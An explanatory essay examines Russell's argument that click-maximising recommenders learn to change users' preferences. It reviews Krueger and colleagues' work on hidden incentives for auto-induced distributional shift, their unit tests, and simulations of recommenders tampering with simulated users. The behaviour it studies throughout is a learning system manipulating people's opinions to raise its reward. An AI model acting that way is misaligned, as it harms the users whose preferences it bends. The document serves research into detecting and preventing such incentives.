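# Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift and Russell's Argument About Recommender Systems

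## Russell's claim that click-maximizing algorithms make users predictable

A recommender is a system that chooses which items (posts, videos, articles) to show a user. Recommenders fill the feeds of TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. They predict what a person will engage with from what the platform knows about that person. According to Ammon News' *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), this includes past posts and interactions as well as details such as age, job, location and marital status. The companies usually keep the code secret, so arguments about what recommenders do to people rely heavily on theory, simulation and partial data.

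In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under human control, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that click-maximizing recommenders learn to change their users to make them more predictable, because predictable users click more. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for any change in a learner's input data that the learner itself causes, and reported small experiments on when learners come to exploit it. The paper differs from Russell's claim, starting with the wording of his argument, although readers often take it as the formal version.

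Russell relies heavily on this claim. He treats it as an early case of what he calls the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people specified badly. He used it this way before the US Senate in December 2023 (Russell 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, from January 2020, noted that Russell's book makes the risk from future AI sound normal partly by building on harms that AI is supposedly already causing.

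### The argument and its later versions

In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that content-selection algorithms on social media typically aim to maximize click-through, the chance that a user clicks on an item shown to them. He argues that an algorithm does better if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it just shows people what they already like. The platform can then pick items that the user will probably click on, and so earn more. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views "tend to be more predictable in which items ..." He concludes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, though he acknowledges that some people also contributed.

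Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage and grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but is surprised by the claim that this is happening now.

Russell's confidence on that point has varied. In a World Economic Forum podcast of January 2022, he said that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies hold the data, and he called the available analyses suggestive but not conclusive. He said the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built." In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee that July, he again based the mechanism on theory and simulations, citing a 2022 study that he wrote with Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan. He based the step from predictability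 to extremism on "common sense." In the December statement, he said without hedging that recommenders "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies", although the evidence he cited had not changed since July.

### What a recommender learns from

Whether an algorithm could learn to make users predictable depends on how engineers train it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives standard definitions of the two main training methods. In supervised learning, an algorithm receives labeled examples and produces a rule for labeling new ones. For a recommender, each example pairs a user with an item, and the label records whether the user clicked. The resulting model estimates the chance that a user will click on each available item, and the recommender shows the item with the highest estimate.

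In reinforcement learning, the algorithm takes actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action. The policy should maximize the expected value of a sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward now, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. In Russell's podcast description the user is nothing but a click history, say the last 100 or 1,000 interactions. The action is the next item and the reward is a click.

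Supervised learning usually relies on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes from the same fixed distribution and none affects any other. This is fairly safe in weather forecasting, in one respect at least, because forecasts do not alter the weather. It is not safe for a recommender. Krueger and colleagues point out that the items it displays can change users' perceptions and preferences or drive users off the platform, so tomorrow's data differ from today's because of what the recommender did. If the i.i.d. assumption held, a recommender could not improve its score by changing users. It is an open question what a learner does when its designers make this assumption and it is false.

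Whether a click-maximizing algorithm favors items that change users depends largely on its horizon. A myopic learner trains only on the immediate result of each action (γ = 0 in the formula). Suppose a user clicks on item A half the time and stays the same afterwards. The user clicks on item B only 30% of the time, but seeing B once changes the user, who then clicks on 90% of similar items. Over ten showings, A every time yields 5 clicks on average, while B followed by nine similar items yields 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4. A myopic learner still picks A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A learner with a long horizon picks B, and with unlimited showings, any γ above one third is enough.

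A supervised click predictor that always shows the item most likely to be clicked behaves like the myopic learner. It may well learn from the data that people who have seen B click a lot, but nothing in its training credits those later clicks to B, so training gives it no incentive to show B. In his podcast account, Russell said the policy maximizes the long-term rate of clicking "just because of the way the algorithm is constructed." That is correct for a reinforcement learner with a large enough γ, but not for every system called a recommendation algorithm.

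### Five premises

The argument needs five things to be true, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. Recommendations can change what people prefer.
2. Changing preferences would raise the recommender's score.
3. The training method can discover this.
4. Recommenders on real platforms do it.
5. The users who result are more predictable and more extreme.

Few people would deny that media can change preferences. In the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?* (2022), Russell says that reading the *Financial Times* does so, and that hundreds of small nudges a day can change a person a great deal. But it is hard to tell whether someone's preferences have changed or they have only learned where to find what they already wanted, and a study that measures only clicks cannot distinguish the two. In Freitas-Groff's example, a viewer discovers a new YouTube channel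 and then clicks on its follow-up videos. The viewer clicks more and has become more predictable, but may want the same things as before.

Freitas-Groff doubts that the gain in score is large enough to matter, because noise and the easier gains from matching people's present tastes would swamp it. The 90% in the example above is a generous assumption. If B moved the user only from 50% to 51%, the recommender would need twenty further showings to recover what it lost by showing B. The point about noise seems weaker. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes roughly 40,000 independent observations in each group, which is far too many for one person but few for an industry whose traffic Russell puts at trillions of events a week. Even with pooled data, the recommender would still have to work out which of several hundred earlier items led to a click today.

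The third premise concerns learning algorithms rather than people, and researchers can test it without any platform's cooperation. Krueger and colleagues address this premise in their experiments. They assume that recommendations can change users, build that assumption into their simulated users, and test which training methods lead a learner to exploit it.

Russell's claim is hard to test on real platforms because companies restrict access to their data. He told the World Economic Forum that not even Facebook's oversight board can see the internal data, and in his July testimony he blamed company secrecy for the lack of large-scale experiments. Even with access, the data would be hard to interpret, because a myopic recommender might make its users more extreme as a side effect, without any training pressure towards that result. The harm to users would be the same, but Russell's explanation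 would be wrong, and shortening the learner's horizon would not help.

The last premise links predictability to extremism, but users can be predictable without being extreme. Someone who opens only cricket scores, and opens all of them, is highly predictable and not at all radical. For extremism to follow, extreme users would have to be either more predictable than devoted followers of harmless subjects or easier to produce. Russell appeals to common sense for the first claim and gives no argument for the second. He also says that producers of clickbait and disinformation have "hijacked" the algorithms' power to change people and create the polarization that suits them. Greater polarization might therefore result as much from what people supply to the feed as from what the recommender has learned.

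### Predictable, satisfied and clicking users

Russell describes the changed user in different ways. In the book, the user becomes more predictable. In the World Economic Forum interview, the user becomes "more susceptible to clicking". In a passage about AI systems in general, *If We Succeed* warns that a machine might mold preferences to make them "easier to satisfy". These are different properties. A user is predictable if a good guess about their next click is usually right, profitable to a platform that earns by the click if they click often, and satisfied if they value what they get.

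Suppose a recommender shows 100 items to each of three users. The first never clicks. The second clicks on half of the items, with no pattern. The third clicks on 90% of items on a single topic, and the recommender, having detected this, shows that user only items on that topic.

| User | Expected clicks per 100 items | How often the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never clicks | 0 | 100% |
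| Clicks on half of everything, without pattern | 50 | 50% |
| Clicks on 90% of items on one topic, and sees only that topic | 90 | 90% |

A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. Predictability by itself therefore has no value to a click-maximizer, and the book's inference from "more predictable" to "more revenue" needs another premise.

Let p be the chance that a user clicks on the best item available. Expected clicks per showing are then p, and the best guess about whether the user will click is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When p is above one half, raising it makes the user both more profitable and more predictable, so Russell's two descriptions agree. When p is below one half, they conflict, because raising p toward one half makes the user more profitable but less predictable. For example, a recommender that raises p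 from 2% to 30% gets fifteen times as many clicks, but the best guess is still "no click" and is now right 70% of the time instead of 98%. So wherever people scroll past most of what they see, a click-maximizer gains by making them less predictable in this sense.

On a more charitable reading, predictability means knowing *which* items a person will click on, and it increases clicks when it lets the recommender find items with a higher chance of a click. Suppose half of a platform's items are about gardening, and a user clicks on all of those and nothing else. A recommender that has not spotted the pattern gets 50 clicks per 100 items, and one that has spotted it gets 100, although the user has not changed. The case that best fits Russell's argument is the user who clicks on half of everything without pattern. No amount of data will help with this person, so the recommender can get more clicks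 only by changing the user, for instance into the single-topic user, for a gain of 40 clicks per 100.

Even then, narrowing the user's interests is only one way to get more clicks. A user who would click on 90% of anything is worth just as much as the single-topic user, and is easier to supply with content. That user fits the description "more susceptible to clicking" well without being extreme, which is another reason not to treat polarization as the natural end point of maximizing clicks.

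The table omits satisfaction because click records don't measure it. Feeds predict engagement whether a post pleases or angers the user, as Ammon News notes, so someone who clicks on 90% of posts about a politician they detest has the same kind of click record as a contented gardener. A person who checks the weather once a day and closes the app is easy to satisfy but gives a click-maximizer few clicks. Researchers can measure the gap between what people value and what feeds amplify, according to the scholar Bernstein, whom Myers quotes in an article for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Asking users may not settle the matter if their preferences have already changed. Russell says in the World Economic Forum interview that a user whom the feed has turned into a neo-fascist believes the new views are right and the old ones were deluded, and that moral philosophy has no agreed answer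 on whether to serve the earlier person or the later one.

The choice of score matters just as much for the paper that supposedly formalizes Russell's argument. Krueger and colleagues introduce their problem with a recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, regardless of how many it gets. For that system, predictability is the objective. A user who never clicks is ideal, and driving away people who are hard to predict would improve the score. Russell's click-maximizer, by contrast, would lose the clicks of everyone it drove away.

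## Definitions and minimal tests of hidden incentives

Readers linked the work of Krueger and colleagues to Russell's argument, which it was not written to formalize. They began the work in spring 2018, and Krueger (2019) presented an early version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a conference workshop on May 6, 2019, some months before *Human Compatible* came out. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-authored that version. The longer paper of September 2020 does not cite the book, and the only work by Russell in its reference list is a 2017 paper on a different subject, which he wrote with four others.

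According to the workshop abstract, meta-learning, the use of an outer loop to select or tune learners, can "create" a hidden incentive. In the 2020 paper, the incentive already exists and meta-learning reveals it. A later version is titled *Revealing the Incentive to Cause Distributional Shift*. Reviewers pointed out that the work is close to performative prediction, a framework from early 2020 for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. The two overlap, but auto-induced distributional shift also covers systems that act rather than predict, and the paper is mainly about when training leads a learner to exploit the shift.

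### Shifts and incentives

Distributional shift is any change over time in the data that a learner receives. It is auto-induced (ADS) when the learner causes it. A crash-prediction model trained in summer will encounter snowy roads in winter, but this is not ADS because the model did not cause the snow. A recommender can cause ADS in two ways. It can change which kinds of user are on the platform, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This is covariate shift, a change in P(x), where x is the user. It can also change what a given kind of user clicks on, which is concept shift, a change in P(y|x), where y is the click. Russell's claim is about concept shift. A recommender could also make its audience more extreme by driving away everyone except extremists, but that would not change anyone's mind.

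ADS can be good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of a collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not happen. The alarm has changed its own data and made its prediction false, as its designers intended.

ADS can also do harm when no incentive is involved. One medical model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been treating those patients more aggressively. If doctors relied on the model and gave such patients less care, the patients would get sicker and the model would become less accurate. A learner trained for accuracy therefore has no incentive to cause this shift.

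The paper defines three properties of an incentive:

- An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would raise measured performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior at a rate above chance.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does it.

An incentive is *hidden* if it is present but not revealed, and the learner behaves as if it did not exist. Machine learning already relies on hidden incentives. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorized the answers, so designers keep the test data out of training.

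A recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict users. This incentive is hidden from a myopic learner, which does not account for how its choices affect who comes back. An outer loop that compares results over a longer period may reveal the incentive. Even then, the learner may not pursue it, either because predicting which items will drive people off is too hard or because there are easier ways to raise the score.

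These terms match three of the five premises in Russell's argument. The second premise is that changing preferences would raise the score, which means that an incentive is present. The third is that the training method can discover this, which means that the incentive is revealed. The fourth is that recommenders on real platforms pursue it. This last match is loose, because under the paper's wording a learner pursues an incentive if it performs the behavior, whatever the reason. A myopic recommender that radicalized its users by accident would therefore qualify, but Russell's argument requires the stronger claim that training pushed it to do so.

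Other researchers have focused on whether an incentive is present. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent's policy is chosen to manipulate part of its environment, such as a user's preferences. They prove criteria for identifying such incentives from a diagram of what influences what. Krueger and colleagues instead study whether a particular training method will find an incentive that is already present.

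Krueger and colleagues care whether an incentive is hidden for a practical reason: a score specifies a goal but not how to reach it. Ideally, designers would penalize every undesirable means, but Krueger and colleagues consider this intractable in real settings. Hiding an incentive discourages a whole class of strategies without anyone having to list them, though it does not forbid them. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its users may still change them, for instance by showing them a good argument. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than training the recommender to keep people as they are.

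### Two tests

A learner's failure to pursue an incentive does not prove that the incentive was hidden, because the learner may be too small, undertrained or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In both, the learner can improve its later results by doing slightly worse now, and it passes if it does not do so.

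The first test is a supervised one. At every step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any input to go on. Both have a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² in one state of the environment, and in the other state y₁ is exactly zero. If the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, the environment will be in the second state at the next step. (This is the numbering in the paper's description of the experiment. Its introduction numbers the targets the other way round.)

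The loss is the squared error. If the learner predicts c for y₂, the expected squared error is 1 + c², so the best prediction is 0, and a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss. But that prediction also removes the variance of y₁ at the next step, which reduces the expected loss by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero for both numbers has an expected loss of 2 per step, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ has an expected loss of about 1.25. Predicting just over 0.5 lowers the total loss whenever σ² is greater than about 0.25.

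Ordinary gradient descent cannot learn this. After each step, it moves its prediction for y₂ slightly towards the latest value of y₂, and those values average zero. The benefit is a smaller error on y₁ one step later, but the algorithm uses that error only to adjust its prediction for y₁.

In the second test, a reinforcement learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its current move and the one before it.

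| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, compared with cooperating, whatever it did on the previous step. Constant defection therefore averages −1/2 per step and constant cooperation averages 0. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives a higher return if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner is supposed to defect.

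Cooperating here means giving up some reward now for a more favorable situation later, as when a recommender shows a less popular item that will make users click more in future. The designers do not want this behavior, so the usual associations of "cooperate" and "defect" are unhelpful.

The learner cannot observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the probability of an action according to the reward that follows. They also ran versions in which cooperating left the immediate reward unchanged or increased it, to distinguish a real bias towards long-term behavior from training noise.

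Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests. They almost never sacrificed present performance for future performance.

### Adding an outer loop

Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners in parallel and stops at regular intervals to compare them. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Many tuning methods only choose settings, but PBT also copies the parameters, which hold what a learner has learned. It can therefore directly spread a policy that exploits ADS, and can do so many times in one training run.

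Learners often failed both tests when population-based training (PBT) was added, although the measure of performance had not changed. PBT ranked them by their loss or reward on the last step of each interval. In the reinforcement test, which Krueger and colleagues ran with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, PBT produced long-term behavior only when populations were large enough and intervals short enough. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, which PBT then copies.

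Short intervals make failure more likely, even though a longer interval looks like a longer horizon. The inner loop pushes towards defection at every step, while the outer loop acts only once per interval, so more frequent selection leaves the inner loop less time to undo the outer loop's effect.

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one of which is that the outer loop works over a longer time scale than the inner loop. To test this, they replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner's parameters to maximize total reward over the last T steps. The learner then cooperated some of the time, but only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer horizon is responsible, because a total over one step includes no future reward. The average rate of cooperation never came close to 100%, whereas it had under PBT with short intervals.

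Horizon cannot be the full explanation, because PBT led to cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's policy and its current state. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the favorable state and to earn more than a learner that usually defects. PBT ranks learners by reward and does not separate the part due to the current move from the part due to the previous one.

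The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because the previous learner in its environment cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. PBT then copies the new defector over the original one. According to the paper, this cycle repeats, but its own rules imply that defection dies out. Both defectors are now in environments where the last action was a defection, so at the following step they earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and PBT starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

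### Q-learning without an outer loop

To show that correlation alone can be enough, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. This algorithm averages the rewards that have followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. In their version, it took a random action 10% of the time.

If each action were paired equally often with both states, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its last action mainly sees the rewards for defecting after defecting (−1/2) and cooperating after cooperating (0). Cooperating can then average as much as defecting or more, even though defecting would earn more at every step. The algorithm treats an action as evidence about the state, much as evidential decision theory ranks actions by what they indicate as well as by what they cause. REINFORCE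 with γ = 0 avoids this mistake because its current policy draws each action at random, independently of the previous one, so it learns that defecting earns 1/2 more.

Cooperation can persist under Q-learning because repeated defection lowers the learner's estimate of the reward for defecting. When a cooperating learner happens to defect, it earns 1/2, and after enough of these trials its average reward for defecting rises above its average for cooperating. The learner then defects several times in a row, receives −1/2 for each repeat, and returns to cooperating once its average for defecting has fallen.

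In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, and the averages for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. In the other 20, it settled on defecting, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Krueger and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 and still saw the failure.

However, this result required starting conditions set by hand. Each learner began with one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and the first state was always the favorable one. Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behavior, but it is weak evidence that Q-learning often goes wrong in practice. It also does not prove that PBT fails for the same reason, though PBT's failure with one-step intervals is better evidence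 of that.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves a favorable state for the next learner. Since PBT ranks learners against one another, helping another learner lowers the cooperator's own rank. No learner revisits a copy between comparisons if there are more learners than steps in that interval.

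In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The exception was a population of 10 with one-step intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping depends on having copies of the environment that are similar and do not affect one another. Such copies are easy to make in a two-action game. On a platform, the nearest equivalent would be to divide users into separate groups and rotate recommenders among them, but the groups would differ from the start, and people in one group would talk to people in another. The method already failed in the paper's simulated news recommender.

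### From the tests to recommenders

The tests bear on Russell's third premise. The PBT results weaken the objection that a supervised click predictor has no incentive to trade clicks today for clicks later, because they show that the inner loop alone does not determine how a learner will behave. A company might train its recommender only on immediate clicks but choose between versions by how much people click over several weeks. That choice is an outer loop with a longer horizon, and it could favor a version that changes users even if no engineer intended this.

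The tests provide little evidence about how strongly it would do so. In the reinforcement test, one move always changes the next reward by twice as much as it lowers the current one, and the learner has only one number to get right. Even then, PBT needed large populations and frequent selection. The effect of one video on what someone clicks next month is presumably far smaller and harder to detect among everything else that person has seen. A training method that fails the unit test could easily miss such an effect, so a failure is better read as a warning about the method than as a prediction about a platform. The tests don't examine the other premises, because Krueger and colleagues built the learner's influence and the reward for it into both environments and included nothing that corresponds to a user's opinions.

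*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, considers giving the prisoner's dilemma test to large language models. The author notes that the test is "basically designed to evaluate learning algorithms, not models." To test a trained model, the tester first has to give it the goal. If the tester explains the goal in a prompt, a failure is hard to interpret and may depend on the wording. The author prefers to train the model further on the game with γ = 0, and would regard a failure after that as fairly strong evidence that something is wrong with the model. A commenter replied that a language model might cooperate only because it was imitating the far-sighted agents in its training text.

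Similarly, watching what a deployed recommender shows people would not reveal whether it had passed or failed the unit test, since an item that changes users may also be the one they are most likely to click on now. To run the test properly, someone would have to apply the platform's training procedure, including how the company picks one version over another, to the toy environment. The company could do this with little effort, but outsiders would first need to know what the procedure is.

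## Simulated recommenders and simulated users

Unlike the unit tests, the third experiment included simulated users. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news site whose recommender could change both who visited and what visitors liked, and tested whether adding population-based training (PBT) increased either change.

### The toy news site

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty g(x) and an interest W(x, y) in each article type y. At every step one user arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top of the page, and the user clicks on one article. The chance that the visitor is of type x is proportional to exp(g(x)), and the chance that this visitor clicks on an article of type y is proportional to exp(W(x, y)).

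If the top article is of type a, two numbers then change for the visitor's type:

g(x) becomes g(x) + 0.03 × W(x, a)

W(x, a) becomes W(x, a) + 0.003

Under the first rule, users come back more often if they like the top article and less often if they dislike it, which is covariate shift. Under the second, seeing a topic always increases a user type's interest in it, which is concept shift. The simulation then rescales that type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, which reduces its interest in the other topics.

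The recommender is a small neural network that learns, by supervised learning, to predict which article each type of user will click on. It chooses the top article by sampling from its predicted probabilities. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners running in parallel on separate copies of the site. They used the same random seeds with and without population-based training (PBT), which compared the learners' accuracy every ten steps.

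With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better prediction could explain the greater shift without PBT having revealed an incentive, because a more accurate recommender puts better-liked articles at the top, which makes users more loyal and strengthens their interests. It is therefore better to compare learners of equal accuracy. In that comparison, PBT produced more shift only above 60% accuracy, and it produced less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners can exploit the shift.

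PBT can favor such learners because the copies of the site become different over time. A learner whose audience has narrowed has an easier prediction task, so it ranks higher and PBT copies it. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift, and it hampered learning without PBT. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this environment because once the copies differ, the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

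### What the result depends on

Krueger and colleagues stress that shift is built into this simulated site. Every recommender changes the users, even one that picks articles at random, so the experiment can only show that PBT adds to the change. The paper's evidence that recommendations can change real people comes from other research, such as experiments in which seeing a fake news story once made people more likely to believe it.

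The result also depends on the initial mix of users being roughly even and on loyalty changing faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests have to change slowly because each change alters the task the learner has to learn. With these settings, a single user type usually dominates the site within a few hundred steps. Much of the effect therefore comes from users leaving, and only the extra change in interests under PBT bears on Russell's claim.

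On this site, a user arrives at every step and clicks on exactly one article, so the total number of clicks is the same whatever the recommender does. Losing users therefore doesn't reduce clicks, whereas a platform that earns money per click would lose revenue.

The printed equations also conflict with the reported results. If the squares of ten interests add up to 1, the chance of a click on one article type is highest when the interest in that type is about 0.95 and the interest in each of the others is about −0.11. The chance is then

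exp(0.95) / (exp(0.95) + 9 × exp(−0.11)) ≈ 24%.

Under the equations as printed, even a perfect predictor would be right at most 24% of the time on average, yet the paper reports accuracies above 60%. The code may have multiplied the interests by a constant before converting them into probabilities (a factor of 2.5 would be just enough), or the paper may measure accuracy in some other way. The comparison between learners with and without PBT may well still hold, but nobody could reproduce the 60% threshold from those equations.

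### From recommendation to opinion to click

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) make the link to Russell explicit in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They describe Russell's concern as one about reinforcement learning, and present the work of Krueger and colleagues as connecting it to auto-induced distributional shift. They also object that population-based training applied to small networks does not represent current recommender research, which uses deep reinforcement learning, with large neural networks. This is a good reason not to treat the toy news site as a forecast. The objection applies less to the unit tests, which show that selection can undo myopic training even in very simple learners.

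Kasirzadeh and Evans start from a diagram of what influences what. A recommender sees only a record of behavior, and identical records can hide different people. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, but nothing in the records distinguishes her from Bob. Clicks therefore depend on a hidden variable, the user's opinions and interests, and recommendations can change that variable. The diagram contains this path:

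recommendation → hidden opinion → later clicks → later reward

Because of this path, the recommender has what Carey, Langlois and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the resulting behavior user tampering, and define it as learnable if influencing opinions would raise the recommender's expected reward. The diagram alone doesn't show whether it would, because it shows what affects what but not by how much. The argument also requires a long horizon, because in the diagram a changed opinion affects only later rewards.

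A second definition covers what a recommender does. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is closer to Russell's meaning than Krueger and colleagues' "pursued", which also covers accidental influence. It is still not exact, because a myopic learner trained on users who have already changed would also learn different recommendations.

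Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated readers of political posts to see whether it would exploit tampering. It recommends 30 posts to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. Of the five users, the "strong left" one initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, and the centrist clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposite side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

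Under this rule, the recommender can gain clicks overall by annoying users early on. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average. If the factor were 1.1, the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post would then rise from 40% to 44%, and the recommender would make up the loss after showing eight left-wing posts.

Over 10,000 test episodes per user, the trained recommender followed a rough pattern with left-wing users. In the first quarter of the episode, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, although these got few clicks, and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on four users who were not in its training. The centrist user received posts that matched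 their initial tastes. The polarization rule does not apply to centrists, so this result is not evidence that moderates are safe, but it does show that the recommender could distinguish users it could change from those it could not.

Tampering earned the recommender little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticks to the one with the best click rate so far, and the rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept converging on tampering when a largely harmless alternative did almost as well. But it also means that the incentive to tamper was weak even in an environment designed to contain one. They avoided deep Q-learning because it might have settled on a safe policy even if a better, tampering one existed, whereas the simpler algorithm they used provably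 converges towards the best policy. Their experiment therefore shows what a near-ideal learner does, but not whether the deep reinforcement learning that they consider representative would find so small a gain.

### Shift without an incentive

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to predict, before a new recommender was deployed, how it would change its users. Russell, one of the paper's four authors, later cited it to the Senate.

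Carroll and colleagues estimate the effects of recommendations from data instead of assuming them. They train a neural network to infer users' preferences, and how these change, from records of what the users saw and chose. They then use the network to simulate the same users with a different recommender, and compare the result with "natural" preference shifts, meaning the changes that would occur if the recommender showed items at random. The comparison is needed because people's preferences also change without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that showing random items only roughly approximates having no recommender.

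Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could know. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and users drift towards preferences that the available content will satisfy better. Users near two points on the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues included these points to give the recommender an incentive to make users more predictable. Their simulation is therefore closer to the wording of Russell's argument than the other two simulations, but it assumes his second premise, that changing preferences raises the score.

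They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had after natural shifts. Rounding accounts for the small differences in the sums.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural-shift preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
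| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, penalized for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their initial preferences. On the sum of the three scores, it did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalized one. The penalized recommender's win is unsurprising because Carroll and colleagues trained it on these same three scores. The table shows that the penalty lowered engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company would be reluctant to accept, though they describe the drop as slight.

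The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but by less, even though its training gave it no incentive to shift them. Changed preferences alone therefore do not prove Russell's mechanism. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyzes a similar case, in which a recommendation algorithm assumes that preferences are fixed while its recommendations change them. The paper treats this influence as an unintended side effect.

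Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and they note that not all real settings have this property. They also write that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured." The study supports Russell's account of what a long-horizon learner would do if changing users increased its reward, but not his later unhedged statement that recommenders are doing this.

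### Language models as users and as learners

Many newer simulations still specify by hand how recommendations affect people. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) writes the opinion dynamics into its model, simulates 100 users over 30 steps, and finds a trade-off between engagement and polarization. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lets users deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. If real people do this, a recommender has less to gain from influencing their preferences than it does in most simulations.

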